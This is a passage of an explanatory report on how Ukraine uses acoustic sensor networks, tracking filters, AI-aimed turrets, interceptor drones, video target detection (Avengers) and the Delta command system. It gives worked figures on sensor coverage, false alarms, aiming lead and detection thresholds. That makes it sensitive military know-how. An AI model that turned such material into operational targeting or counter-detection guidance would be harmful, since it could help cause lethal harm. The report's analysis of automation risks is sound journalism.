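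There is less evidence on how well the network performs. UNITED24 Media credits it with helping to stop 80 of 84 drones in one attack, but that result also depended on the gunners, and a single attack doesn't establish average performance. It also reports that Ukraine tracks 20% of incoming targets by sound alone, and that Russian attempts to alter the drones' noise reduced the system's accuracy by only 3%. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from NATO's assistance mission, repeats the figure of 80 out of 84 but lists UNITED24 Media among its sources, so it isn't independent confirmation.

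More detail is available on Zvook, though it dates from 2024. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*, which summarises a report in The Economist, gives a range of 5 km for drones and 7 km for cruise missiles. Curved dishes half a metre across concentrate the sound on the microphone. An alert reaches Delta in less than 12 seconds, with a nine-second recording for a person to check. According to Charter97's account of the same report, Zvook had about 270 stations, and crews in the areas they covered often switched on their radar only after an alert.

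Zvook's head, Sergeant Marian Sulym, put the false alarm rate at about 1.6%. He probably meant that 1.6% of alerts were false, because if the software had wrongly flagged 1.6% of all nine-second stretches of sound, 270 stations would have produced about 1,700 false alarms an hour.

Small electric FPV drones are much harder to detect. Zvook makes a different sensor for them and recommends placing one every 400 to 600 metres, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. A single row along 1,000 km of front would require about 2,000 sensors.

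### From scattered detections to a track

One microphone shows only that something is within a few kilometres. Several microphones at the same station can also give its direction. In 2024 Zvook was developing a four-microphone array accurate to about 5 degrees, which at 5 km means an error of more than 400 metres to either side. Bearings from two stations give a position, and bearings from more stations reduce the error. When stations have only one microphone each, software can estimate a position from which stations picked up the sound, when, and how loudly.

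Sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km, which adds to the difficulty. In that time a Shahed flying at 180 km/h moves more than 700 metres, and a jet drone at 500 km/h moves about 2 km. The alert may take another 12 seconds to arrive. Software therefore has to estimate the drone's current position from earlier measurements.

The standard tool is a tracking filter, usually some version of the Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s. The filter stores estimates of the drone's position and velocity, and how uncertain each one is. It uses the velocity to predict where the drone will be at the next measurement, then takes a point between the prediction and the measurement as its new estimate. The less certain the prediction, the closer the new estimate is to the measurement.

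Suppose the filter predicts that a drone has flown 500 metres since the last update, give or take 100 metres. A sensor then measures 600 metres, give or take 200. The prediction's margin of error is half as large, so the filter gives it four times the weight. The new estimate is 520 metres, give or take about 90. The filter also raises its estimate of the drone's speed slightly, since the drone seems to have flown further than expected, and then makes its next prediction.

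If no measurement arrives, the filter keeps predicting and the uncertainty grows until a new detection reduces it or the software drops the track. The same method combines data from different sensors, with a precise radar measurement shifting the estimate much more than a rough bearing. This is ordinary statistics and needs no machine learning. Matching detections to tracks is the difficult part. When twenty drones fly close together, a wrong match can swap two tracks or create one for a drone that doesn't exist.

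Ukraine's forces view many of these tracks in Sky Map, software from the makers of Sky Fortress that combines radar and other sensor data on one display. An April 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post describes Sky Map as one of the military's main command platforms and says it was also in use at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

### How false alarms add up

Even very good sensors cause trouble in a network of thousands, because their false alarms add up. If 10,000 sensors each give one false alarm every 100 hours, the network gives 100 false alarms an hour, far too many for gun crews to chase.

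A simple remedy is to ignore an alarm unless one of the sensor's four nearest neighbours also raises one in the same minute. Each neighbour has a 1 in 6,000 chance of giving a false alarm in a particular minute, so the chance that any of the four does is about 1 in 1,500. Because each coincidence involves two sensors' alarms, 100 false alarms an hour would fall to 100 ÷ 1,500 ÷ 2, or about one every 30 hours, a 3,000-fold reduction.

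Requiring two sensors to confirm a drone also makes real drones easier to miss. If 14,000 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine and had the same range as Zvook's, about two would be within range of any given point. If each independently detects 80% of passing drones, at least one of the two will detect 96%, but both will detect only 64%. A drone that flies on will pass more sensors, but the defenders will have lost time.

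The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so a false alarm at one sensor doesn't make one at a neighbouring sensor more likely. Wind breaks that assumption because it affects neighbouring sensors at the same time. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) identifies wind and background noise as the main difficulties of acoustic detection. Suppose a storm raises the rate to one false alarm an hour at each of 500 sensors in an area. Even if those alarms occur at random times, the area will produce about 17 confirmed false alarms an hour, and more if the same gust sets off several sensors at once.

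Traffic can be even more misleading. A loud motorcycle on a main road may set off one sensor after another, in the right order and at a steady speed, producing a convincing track. Software can reject the track for being too slow or for following a road. Checking it against another kind of sensor also helps, since a motorcycle won't give a radar echo at an altitude of 200 metres. A person who listens to the recording may identify the sound in seconds.

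### Guns that aim themselves

Soldiers with heavy machine guns on pickup trucks shoot down many of the slower drones. Jet-powered drones can cut these crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Faster drones are also harder to hit because gunners have to aim further ahead of them. If a bullet takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, the gunner has to aim 75 metres ahead of a Shahed flying at 180 km/h and about 200 metres ahead of one flying at 500 km/h.

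Software can do this aiming. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, published in October 2026, describes a turret with a heavy machine gun. Radar data directs its camera to the right part of the sky. The software has to distinguish drones from birds. It then tracks the drone, works out its speed and course, and calculates how far ahead to aim, while the operator monitors the system.

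By then, more than 12 Sky Sentinels were on duty in Kyiv, at about $150,000 each, and their targets now included jet drones. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 of them. The general idea is old. The American Phalanx, a naval gun in production since 1978, can find, track and engage targets automatically.

Other turrets protect troops near the front. In May 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, said that more than ten units were using a turret that detects a drone, tracks it and predicts its path before the operator presses a button to confirm. He stressed that it also works against fibre-optic drones. He also showed video of it in combat, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones*, but video of successful shots doesn't show how often the turret misses.

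*Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) describes turrets in which an operator presses a button to give the order to shoot, but software controls where the turret aims and exactly when it fires.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also sends drones to ram or blow up other drones. One of the most widely used is the P1-Sun, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, which costs about $3,000 according to *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). By July, the P1-Sun had reportedly downed more than 5,500 drones, according to *Ukraine's latest interceptor drone is already chasing Russia's fastest Shahed drones* (Udinmwen, 2026). Ukraine's security council claims in *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* that more than 60% of interceptor missions succeed, though it is unclear what it counts as a success.

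Human pilots carried out most of these interceptions without AI. The P1-Sun Long adds onboard recognition. Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* reports that the drone can lock on to a target up to 1 km away, depending on the camera, and that its software runs on an ordinary processor. SkyFall trained the software on combat recordings, simulations and a device that imitates a Shahed's heat.

Maria Varenikova of the New York Times described a test in a Ukrainian forest in June 2026, in an article that Low (2026) reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. The crew launched a lightweight replica of a Shahed. The software detected it long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew the interceptor closer until the shape was clear, ordered the software to follow the target and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was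 close enough to hit, the pilot pressed a button to order the final attack.

SkyFall told the newspaper that its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November, among thousands of interceptions overall. This suggests that the software works in combat, but without a count of misses, we can't tell whether it hits more often than a good pilot.

A competing company, MaXon, has automated more of the process. Fedorov says its system automates 95% of an interception: an operator selects the target and authorises the attack, then the software flies the interceptor to the drone, identifies the drone and homes in on it. The interceptor could not yet launch by itself. SkyFall said it was testing interceptors that take off automatically once radar detects an attack.

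Onboard recognition helps only if the interceptor gets close enough to use it. The P1-Sun, with a top speed of 310 km/h according to RBC-Ukraine, can chase a Shahed flying at 180 km/h and close the last kilometre in about 28 seconds. It can't catch a jet drone flying at 500 km/h from behind, so it has to be in the drone's path before the drone arrives. If they meet head-on, they close the last kilometre in four to five seconds, so a tracking error that would hardly matter against a Shahed could leave the interceptor out of position.

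Jet drones get through more often than Russia's other drones. Ukraine's General Staff reported that in one week of November 2026 its forces shot down 77% of jet drones and neutralised 91% of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By Euromaidan Press' count, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones that week. In early December Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, put the shoot-down rate for jet drones at 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

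### The risk to friendly aircraft

A neural network trained to recognise a Shahed learns its shape, heat or sound, none of which shows who is flying it. Ukraine flies its own long-range propeller drones, which may look and sound much like Russian ones. Larger military aircraft can carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal, but many small drones have none.

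The sky is also crowded. The defence ministry lists fighters, army aviation, missile units, mobile gun crews, drone operators and jammers as all working against the same targets. Some crewed aircraft fly very close to those targets. In October 2026 Militarnyi reported that a Ukrainian Mirage fighter had shot down a Russian cruise missile with its cannon. A turret or interceptor that selects the wrong object nearby could kill the pilot.

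There seems to be no public record of an AI turret or interceptor hitting a friendly aircraft in this war, but armies rarely publicise such accidents. The usual precautions are to reserve routes and heights for friendly flights, tell gun crews when to hold fire, and mark friendly aircraft on the shared display. These precautions fail if a flight is missing from the display or if the software swaps two tracks. The operator can still refuse to fire, but someone who has six seconds to decide and has seen many correct alerts may fire without checking the target. Automatic launch would remove one of the remaining chances to catch a mistake, because the interceptor would take off before anyone had looked at the target.

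## How does software recognise targets in drone video?

Interceptor drones use neural networks to detect a Shahed against the sky. Ukraine uses similar networks to find vehicles, guns and soldiers in video from reconnaissance drones. These targets are much harder to distinguish from their background. For example, a truck may stand under trees, beside a barn or among wrecked trucks.

### From a video frame to a point on the map

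The defence ministry doesn't say which network Avengers runs. Researchers who work on drone images often use detectors from the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which are fast enough for live video and follow typical steps.

Software first shrinks each video frame, because a smaller image needs less calculation. The detectors in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) and *DGE-YOLO* (2025) both use images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking affects the detection of small targets most. If a drone 1,000 metres up films 200 metres of ground in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide reduces a 7-metre tank from 67 pixels long to 22, and a person half a metre across from 5 pixels to fewer than 2. Engineers can keep the detail by cutting the full frame into tiles and running the detector on each, but six tiles take about six times as long to process as one shrunken frame.

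The network then proposes candidate boxes. YOLOv8, a common detection network, lays three grids over the picture, with 80, 40 and 20 cells to a side, and proposes one box per cell, or 8,400 in all. Each box comes with four numbers for its position and size, and a score between 0 and 1 for every class of object. A box around the truck might score 0.81 for "truck" and 0.30 for "armoured vehicle". Nearly all the other boxes contain only field or trees and score close to zero. A score of 0.81 can be taken to mean that the network is right 81% of the time only if tests on known examples have confirmed it.

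Next, the software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, five boxes might remain, four around the truck and one around the barn with a score of 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the barn's box, but it would also have removed the box around a second truck, half hidden by branches, that scored 0.58 a minute earlier.

The four boxes around the truck are duplicates, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 20 high, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 600 pixels and cover 1,000, so their overlap is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box. The same rule can delete the box around a second, real vehicle when two trucks park so close together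 that their boxes overlap by more than the limit.

In video, the software must also link the boxes from frame to frame so that one truck doesn't produce hundreds of alerts. Linking is harder when frames arrive slowly, the problem that *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) addresses. A truck driving at 40 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames at 25 frames a second, but more than 5 metres at 2 frames a second, when the next truck in the column may be where the first one was. Software can also ignore any box that appears in only one or two frames. This removes brief false detections but not the barn, which resembles a truck in every frame.

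The software now has to work out where the truck is on the ground. It needs the drone's position and height, the direction of the camera and the width of its view. Over flat ground, the horizontal distance is:

distance = height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

At 30 degrees below the horizon, the truck is about 1,730 metres away. If the truck isn't in the centre of the picture, the software adjusts the direction. In a view 40 degrees wide, an object halfway between the centre and the right-hand edge lies about 10 degrees to the right of where the camera is pointing.

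An error of one degree in the camera's angle moves the estimated position by about 70 metres here, but by 500 metres or more when the camera points only 10 degrees below the horizon. If the truck stands on ground 100 metres higher than the software assumes, the estimate at 30 degrees is about 170 metres too far away. If spoofing has shifted the drone's satellite fix by 300 metres, the estimated position of every target in the video shifts by the same distance.

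Finally, a person reviews the alert. In this example the reviewer rejects the barn, accepts the truck, and adds it to Delta's shared map. The reviewer also has to judge whose truck it is, since both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

### What Ukraine says about Avengers

Nearly all the public figures come from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which developed the system:

- In September 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, said that Avengers was detecting 12,000 vehicles and other items of equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras.
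- In 2025 it took the system to a conference in London. According to the ministry's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, Avengers could identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds.
- In August 2026 the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* put the volume at more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and repeated the 70%.

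The ministry doesn't say whether a tank that three drones film counts once or three times towards the 12,000. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, which covers an announcement of March 2026, credits the system with helping to detect "thousands of potential targets each month". The older figure implies roughly 50,000 a month, which would be an odd number to describe as "thousands". It is also unclear whether the 2.2 seconds start when the vehicle enters the picture or when the software receives the frame.

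The 70% figure has not changed since 2025, although the ministry says it keeps training the network on new data. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* was still quoting the 2025 statement in October 2026. The figure may come from one old test. The ministry declined to give Reuters information about Avengers for a December 2024 article on Ukraine's war data, which West Hawaii Today carried as *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*.

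The system also seems to process only a small part of the available video. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day*. That is over 2 million a month, so 100,000 would be less than 5%, if the ministry counts streams the same way for both figures. This may be because Avengers works mainly on reconnaissance video, since FPV pilots are usually flying at targets that somebody has already found. In 2025 Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, said the 50,000 monthly streams at that time came from fixed-wing drones along the front, according to the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*.

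### Why finding 70% is not 70% accuracy

The ministry describes the 70% as a share of the enemy equipment that appears in the video, so the figure is recall, although press reports sometimes call it accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all the software's answers that are correct, including when it correctly reports that a clip is empty. Precision is a third measure, the share of alerts that are real.

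An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Drones record 1,000 clips with one enemy vehicle each and 100,000 clips with none. The detector finds 700 of the vehicles, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty clips, which adds 1,000 false alerts. The results are:

- recall = 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%
- precision = 700 ÷ (700 + 1,000) = 41%
- accuracy = (700 + 99,000) ÷ 101,000 = 98.7%

A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.0% accurate on the same clips, so accuracy is a nearly useless measure when most of the footage is empty.

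Precision depends heavily on the amount of empty footage and the false-alarm rate. With a million empty clips instead of 100,000, the same detector would produce 10,000 false alerts and its precision would fall to 6.5%. With the original 100,000 clips and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would be 87.5%.

Even 41% could be good enough if a person checks the alerts. If each clip lasts ten seconds, watching all 101,000 would take about 280 hours, while checking the 1,700 alerts would take less than five. The reviewers would never see the 300 vehicles that the software missed, but without the software they might not have watched most of those clips. At 41%, a weapon that acted on alerts without review would attack something that isn't a target more often than not.

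The ministry's statements about the 70% figure, from 2025 to August 2026, include neither precision nor a false-alarm rate for Avengers, and it does not appear to publish them elsewhere. This is a serious gap, because engineers can raise recall by lowering the confidence threshold and accepting more false alerts. A detector with 70% recall may be excellent or nearly unusable, depending on how often it mistakes other objects, such as barns, for trucks.

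Recall is also hard to measure because someone has to know how many vehicles were in the video. That count normally comes from people who label the footage, and they miss well-hidden vehicles too. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the test footage, the labellers notice 800, and the detector finds 560 of those. Its measured recall is 70%, but if it misses all 200 that the labellers missed, its true recall is 56%.

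### Night video and people on foot

The August 2026 statement is broader than the earlier ones. It says the system detects 70% of "all enemy targets" and helps identify them "both day and night", and it lists infantry among the classes in the training data. But in *Smart weapons*, which the ministry published soon afterwards, the 70% again refers only to "enemy equipment", which is probably the safer wording. Neither text gives a separate figure for infantry or for night video. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article the ministry prepared, adds that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but it also gives no figures for this.

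An overall detection rate can hide a large difference between day and night. If 80% of the vehicles in a test appear in daylight and the rest at night, a detector that finds 78% of the daytime vehicles and 38% of the night-time ones has an overall rate of 70%.

At night, drones use thermal cameras, which record heat, so a warm engine stands out. Infrared can even show a vehicle better than an ordinary camera. *DGE-YOLO* used 28,439 pairs of colour and infrared drone pictures of roads, car parks and housing, and took its labels from the infrared ones because these showed the targets more completely. Thermal pictures look quite different from daylight ones, so a network needs examples of both. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026) that thermal tracking at night and tracking in daylight each need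 their own training and evaluation.

The detector in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* scored 0.898 out of 1 for mean average precision on thermal pictures taken from the air. This measure combines precision and recall over many thresholds and averages the result across classes. People and bicycles were harder to detect than cars because they are smaller. The detector scored only 0.70 on "other vehicles" because the training set had too few of them. It scored 0.995 on drones, but the drones in both the training and test pictures were synthetic, so the result may not carry over to real ones.

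Those pictures show ordinary civilian scenes. Public military images taken at night are harder to find. For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) made their own greyscale, thermal and night-vision versions of a public set of military drone images, because the original did not cover the range of real conditions. A soldier lying still under a thermal blanket is much harder to recognise than anything in these tests, and only Ukraine and Russia are likely to have many pictures of soldiers hidden this way.

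### Where the training pictures come from

Ukraine's main collection holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from Delta. To label a frame, a person draws a box around each object and selects its class. Myronenko said in 2025 that thousands of new videos arrived every day and that a dedicated team labelled them continuously. Steckler and Winter-Levy write in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026) that the labellers have direct combat experience. Someone who has hidden a howitzer under branches is more likely to notice one, so this experience should help with the hard cases.

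At 30 seconds a frame, labelling 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, a year of full-time work for roughly 20 people. "Walrus", another of the National Guard's developers, told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labelling are always among the most expensive and time-consuming parts, and that good labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and said that his system had trained on "millions" of videos.

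Hours of footage are a poor guide to how much a network can learn. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a video report by Ritters (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, puts Ukraine's archive at more than 2 million hours, with over five terabytes added daily. By comparison, 5 million frames played at 25 frames a second would last less than 56 hours. Using so small a fraction of the archive wastes less than these figures suggest, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and most of the footage presumably shows empty fields. Labelling a thousand frames of one parked tank would teach the network little more than labelling ten.

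New training images are more useful than additional old ones. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's World Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures, and a network trained on older pictures may not recognise a tank covered in these. Analysts who spoke to Euromaidan Press thought Ukraine was well ahead of Russia in keeping its data in one searchable place. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military at the research organisation CNA, described Russia's equivalents as a patchwork, mostly for higher commanders.

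### Sharing the footage without handing it over

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's government approved a project to let manufacturers train their models on this data, Interfax-Ukraine reported, citing a statement by Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko. A developer sends its training code to the ministry's secure platform, Avengers Labs, and the training takes place there. Normally, developers download pictures and train a network on their own computers. Myronenko, by then the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers using Avengers Labs cannot copy or extract the data.

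Ritters describes this as "direct access" to the footage, which doesn't fit the ministry's account. The restriction protects secrets, since a video can show where a unit operates and how it attacks. It also gives Ukraine bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that a partner who had copied the videos could leave, while one who depends on the platform has to stay on good terms with Ukraine to get new data. But developers learn a lot from looking at their network's mistakes, which will be harder if they can't freely browse the pictures.

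Ukrainian companies received access to the platform in August 2026. The ministry checks applicants for ties to Russia, sanctions and business in occupied territory, then signs a licensing agreement with them. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August, and a month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British ministry particularly wants technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. She adds that Ukraine had previously given allies training data, but not access to the platform.

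The Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform that opened in January 2026, concentrates on aerial targets. It offers ordinary and thermal pictures of Shaheds and other drones, taken in different weather and at different times of day, mainly for companies that build interceptors. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* lists the American company Palantir among its creators.

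In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, labelled for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train their own models on it, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not say where the footage came from or which defence customers the company works with. Enabled Intelligence also has a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose Maven programme uses AI to analyse imagery.

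### What real footage adds, and what it leaves out

The argument for training on real footage is that simulations omit whatever their designers didn't think of. Battlefield video contains smoke, mud, broken signals, burnt-out vehicles and drivers who swerve when they hear a drone. In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) argue that developing AI on such messy and variable data makes it more robust and reliable. This is plausible, since the radio classifiers trained only on simulated signals did badly on real ones. But no public test seems to compare a target detector trained with Ukrainian footage to a version trained without it.

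The footage comes from one war, mostly over flat farmland and ruined towns, and shows the equipment of two armies with a common Soviet inheritance. Kant's claim to DefenseScoop that it covers "every weather condition" and "every terrain type" is a sales pitch. Steckler and Winter-Levy expect the footage to lose value as warfare changes, but they think American and Israeli footage, mostly from operations against weaker opponents, cannot replace it for now.

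A collection of combat video can also contain too many successes. This bias is strongest in public clips because units post their hits. The vehicle-tracking benchmark mentioned above drew its 18,421 frames from Telegram, X and YouTube, and its makers looked for videos taken from high up that showed at least two vehicles. A tracker that does well on such clips can still fail to follow a single truck that keeps disappearing behind trees.

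This should affect Delta's live streams less, since the system receives them before anyone knows how a mission will end. They still aren't a random sample, because jamming cuts off the video of many drones that fail. Ukraine also rewards units for strikes that they confirm in Delta, so crews have more reason to save a clear hit than a miss. Hidden equipment causes the most awkward distortion. If nobody notices a camouflaged gun in a frame, it gets no label, so training treats that part of the picture as background and the network learns to ignore the kind of target that people also overlook.

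### Export and consent

Kot and colleagues describe battlefield data as a "club good", meaning that one member's use doesn't leave less for the others, but the owner can exclude outsiders. They want defence ministries to manage the club, because private companies now collect much of the data and governments risk losing control of it. Avengers Labs is close to what they recommend. The collection in Virginia is harder to judge because the public doesn't know who supplied the footage or on what terms.

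Even if the videos stay secure, a company presumably leaves Avengers Labs with a trained network, which it could build into products for other customers unless its licence forbids that. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a planned use of Ukrainian data outside the war, in a trial that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The trial will first protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and the government suggests using the technology later at airports, prisons and railways.

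Russian soldiers filmed by the drones attacking them did not agree to have the footage used to train AI, and neither did civilians who happened to be in view. The Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and delays its release, but Livingstone says this is to protect personnel who are still fighting. Kramer, in *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models*, reported ethical concerns about using videos of drones targeting people, and noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight. The issue of consent extends beyond targeting, since Kant named parcel delivery as one of the likely early commercial uses of his company's collection.

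## How do command systems turn a sighting into a strike?

After a reviewer has confirmed a truck in a drone's video, someone still has to decide whether to attack it, find a weapon within range and tell its crew where to aim. Ukraine does much of this work in Delta, and neural networks do only a small part of it. Delta shows soldiers a map backed by a database of what units have reported, and it includes tools for video, chat and flight planning.

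### From a volunteers' map to an army-wide system

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who were flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine by 2014. According to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (2026), by Méheut and Konovalova of the New York Times, each sighting reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. To solve this, the volunteers built a shared digital map on which they could mark targets. CEPA dates the first version to 2015, while *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates it to 2016. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, says that NATO paid for the work and that the Ukrainian army resisted it for years, preferring paper maps and radios.

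Honchar also says he used Delta in Kyiv in early 2022 to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks passing their houses, and that Ukrainian troops then attacked the weak points this revealed. The Japan Times (2022) dates Delta's first wide use later, reporting in November that headquarters had deployed the system three months earlier, after hardly any testing in battle. Both accounts may be right, if a few people used Delta in Kyiv before the rest of the army received it.

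Official adoption took three more years:

- In February 2023 the government approved Delta and allowed it to run on cloud servers abroad, as The Kyiv Independent reported. The defence ministry's innovation centre took over development from the volunteers that year.
- In August 2024 Ukraine put Delta into service for all its defence and security forces, a decision covered in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units*.
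- On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its use at every level of command. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* calls it the "unified source for data exchange".

Rozouvan wrote in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers’ across AFU*, for the defence publisher Janes, that it was unclear when the armed forces would complete the ordered switch to Delta, and that another program, Kropyva, was still popular.

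By mid-2026 soldiers were adding more than 8 million objects a month to the map, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Delta was carrying 75,000 video streams a day. In June it recorded 200,218 drone strikes, up from 105,798 in January.

A strike in this count is a confirmed hit on soldiers, vehicles, weapons or shelters, or an enemy drone shot down. The count leaves out misses, so it can't show how often attacks succeed. The ministry also says that Delta collected 820,000 reports of results over the past year. But if monthly strikes rose steadily from January to June, those six months alone would total about 900,000, so the two figures probably count different things. Both figures are better evidence of how heavily soldiers use Delta than of how much damage the strikes do.

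### One sighting, step by step

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a howitzer at the edge of a wood. The video goes to Vezha, a program that a Territorial Defence battalion wrote and the ministry built into Delta in 2024. An operator at a command post selects feeds by unit and area, and can watch video from a neighbouring unit's drones as easily as from their own.

Avengers then marks the howitzer as a probable target. At a command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the screens showed green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces and orange ones where it was hard to tell which side was which. Both armies use many of the same vehicles, so the colour is only a tentative identification.

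A person looks at the picture, decides what the object is and publishes it to a layer of the map. According to Andreasen's Modern War Institute article, the new record contains the coordinates, time, image, source and the name or handle of the person who reported it. Delta can alert users who have asked for notices about that area. Anyone unsure whether the howitzer is still there can message the crew that saw it.

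The commander responsible for the area decides whether to attack. Strike crews check whether they have the range, the right warhead and enough time. A module called Target Hub holds lists of targets and lets commanders assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Another module, Mission Control, is a spreadsheet-like timetable of drone flights. Crews enter when, where and why they will fly, so that they don't compete for a frequency or fly into friendly jamming.

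In a case that New York Times reporters watched, a duty officer entered the coordinates of a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed. The officer then shared the coordinates and the footage with two more units, whose drone crews could make their own attempts.

Finally, the crew records the result. Another officer showed the reporters the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed when Ukrainian forces had first seen the gun, how many times they had attacked it and which units had carried out the attacks. The next crew can use this history to avoid hitting a wreck or repeating an approach that has already failed.

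Of these steps, only the alert from Avengers needs a trained network, unless the attacking drone also has terminal guidance. The others use a database, a map, video streaming, messaging and a timetable. Even the automatic notice about a new howitzer needs no AI, because the software only checks whether the coordinates fall inside an area the user has drawn.

A shared record can also spread mistakes quickly. The most common mistake is probably an entry that was correct but has gone out of date. According to the CSIS study of Delta, the system never deletes data, and a vehicle driving at 30 km/h can be 5 km away ten minutes after a sighting. Delta therefore shows the time and status of each object and lets users filter out old entries. An FPV pilot can also check the target through the drone's camera just before the strike, but an artillery crew has no such view unless another drone is watching.

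Duplicate reports are another problem. Three crews may report the same howitzer from different directions, and it may appear on the map as three guns because a small error in a camera's angle can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres. Intelligence teams can merge the entries, and software could help by suggesting a merge when similar objects appear close together. But a rule loose enough to combine all three reports would also combine two separate guns standing side by side.

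Some reports are already false when someone enters them. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, summarising a 2025 study by the security expert Kateryna Aniskina, lists informants and chatbots among Delta's sources, as well as drones, radar and satellites. Delta converts everything into a standard format, which prevents misunderstandings about what someone entered but doesn't make the entry true. If somebody enters a wooden decoy as a howitzer, every user will see a howitzer. The best protection is to keep the original image with the record and look for a second, independent source, such as a radio intercept from the same place.

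### What a headquarters adds to the delay

In a hierarchical system, a report passes through several offices before an order comes back. Some of the delay comes from retyping information. Andreasen describes American crews who report a position by voice or chat and send a screenshot to a staff section. Staff may then enter the target into one program for the shared map and type it again into another for the artillery. If five people each take three minutes in turn, the target has 15 minutes to move. When everyone can open the same record, an analyst can check the identification while a strike crew prepares its drone.

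A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told the New York Times that it once took at least 20 minutes to fire the first artillery round after an enemy position was reported, and now takes three to five. A soldier walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.7 km in 20 minutes, but about 400 metres in five.

This is one officer's estimate, and Delta may not be the only reason for the shorter time. The developers of ARMOR, a separate program that calculates how to aim guns and mortars, claim it cut the time to engage a target from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* also applied the officer's figure to drone strikes, though he was talking about artillery.

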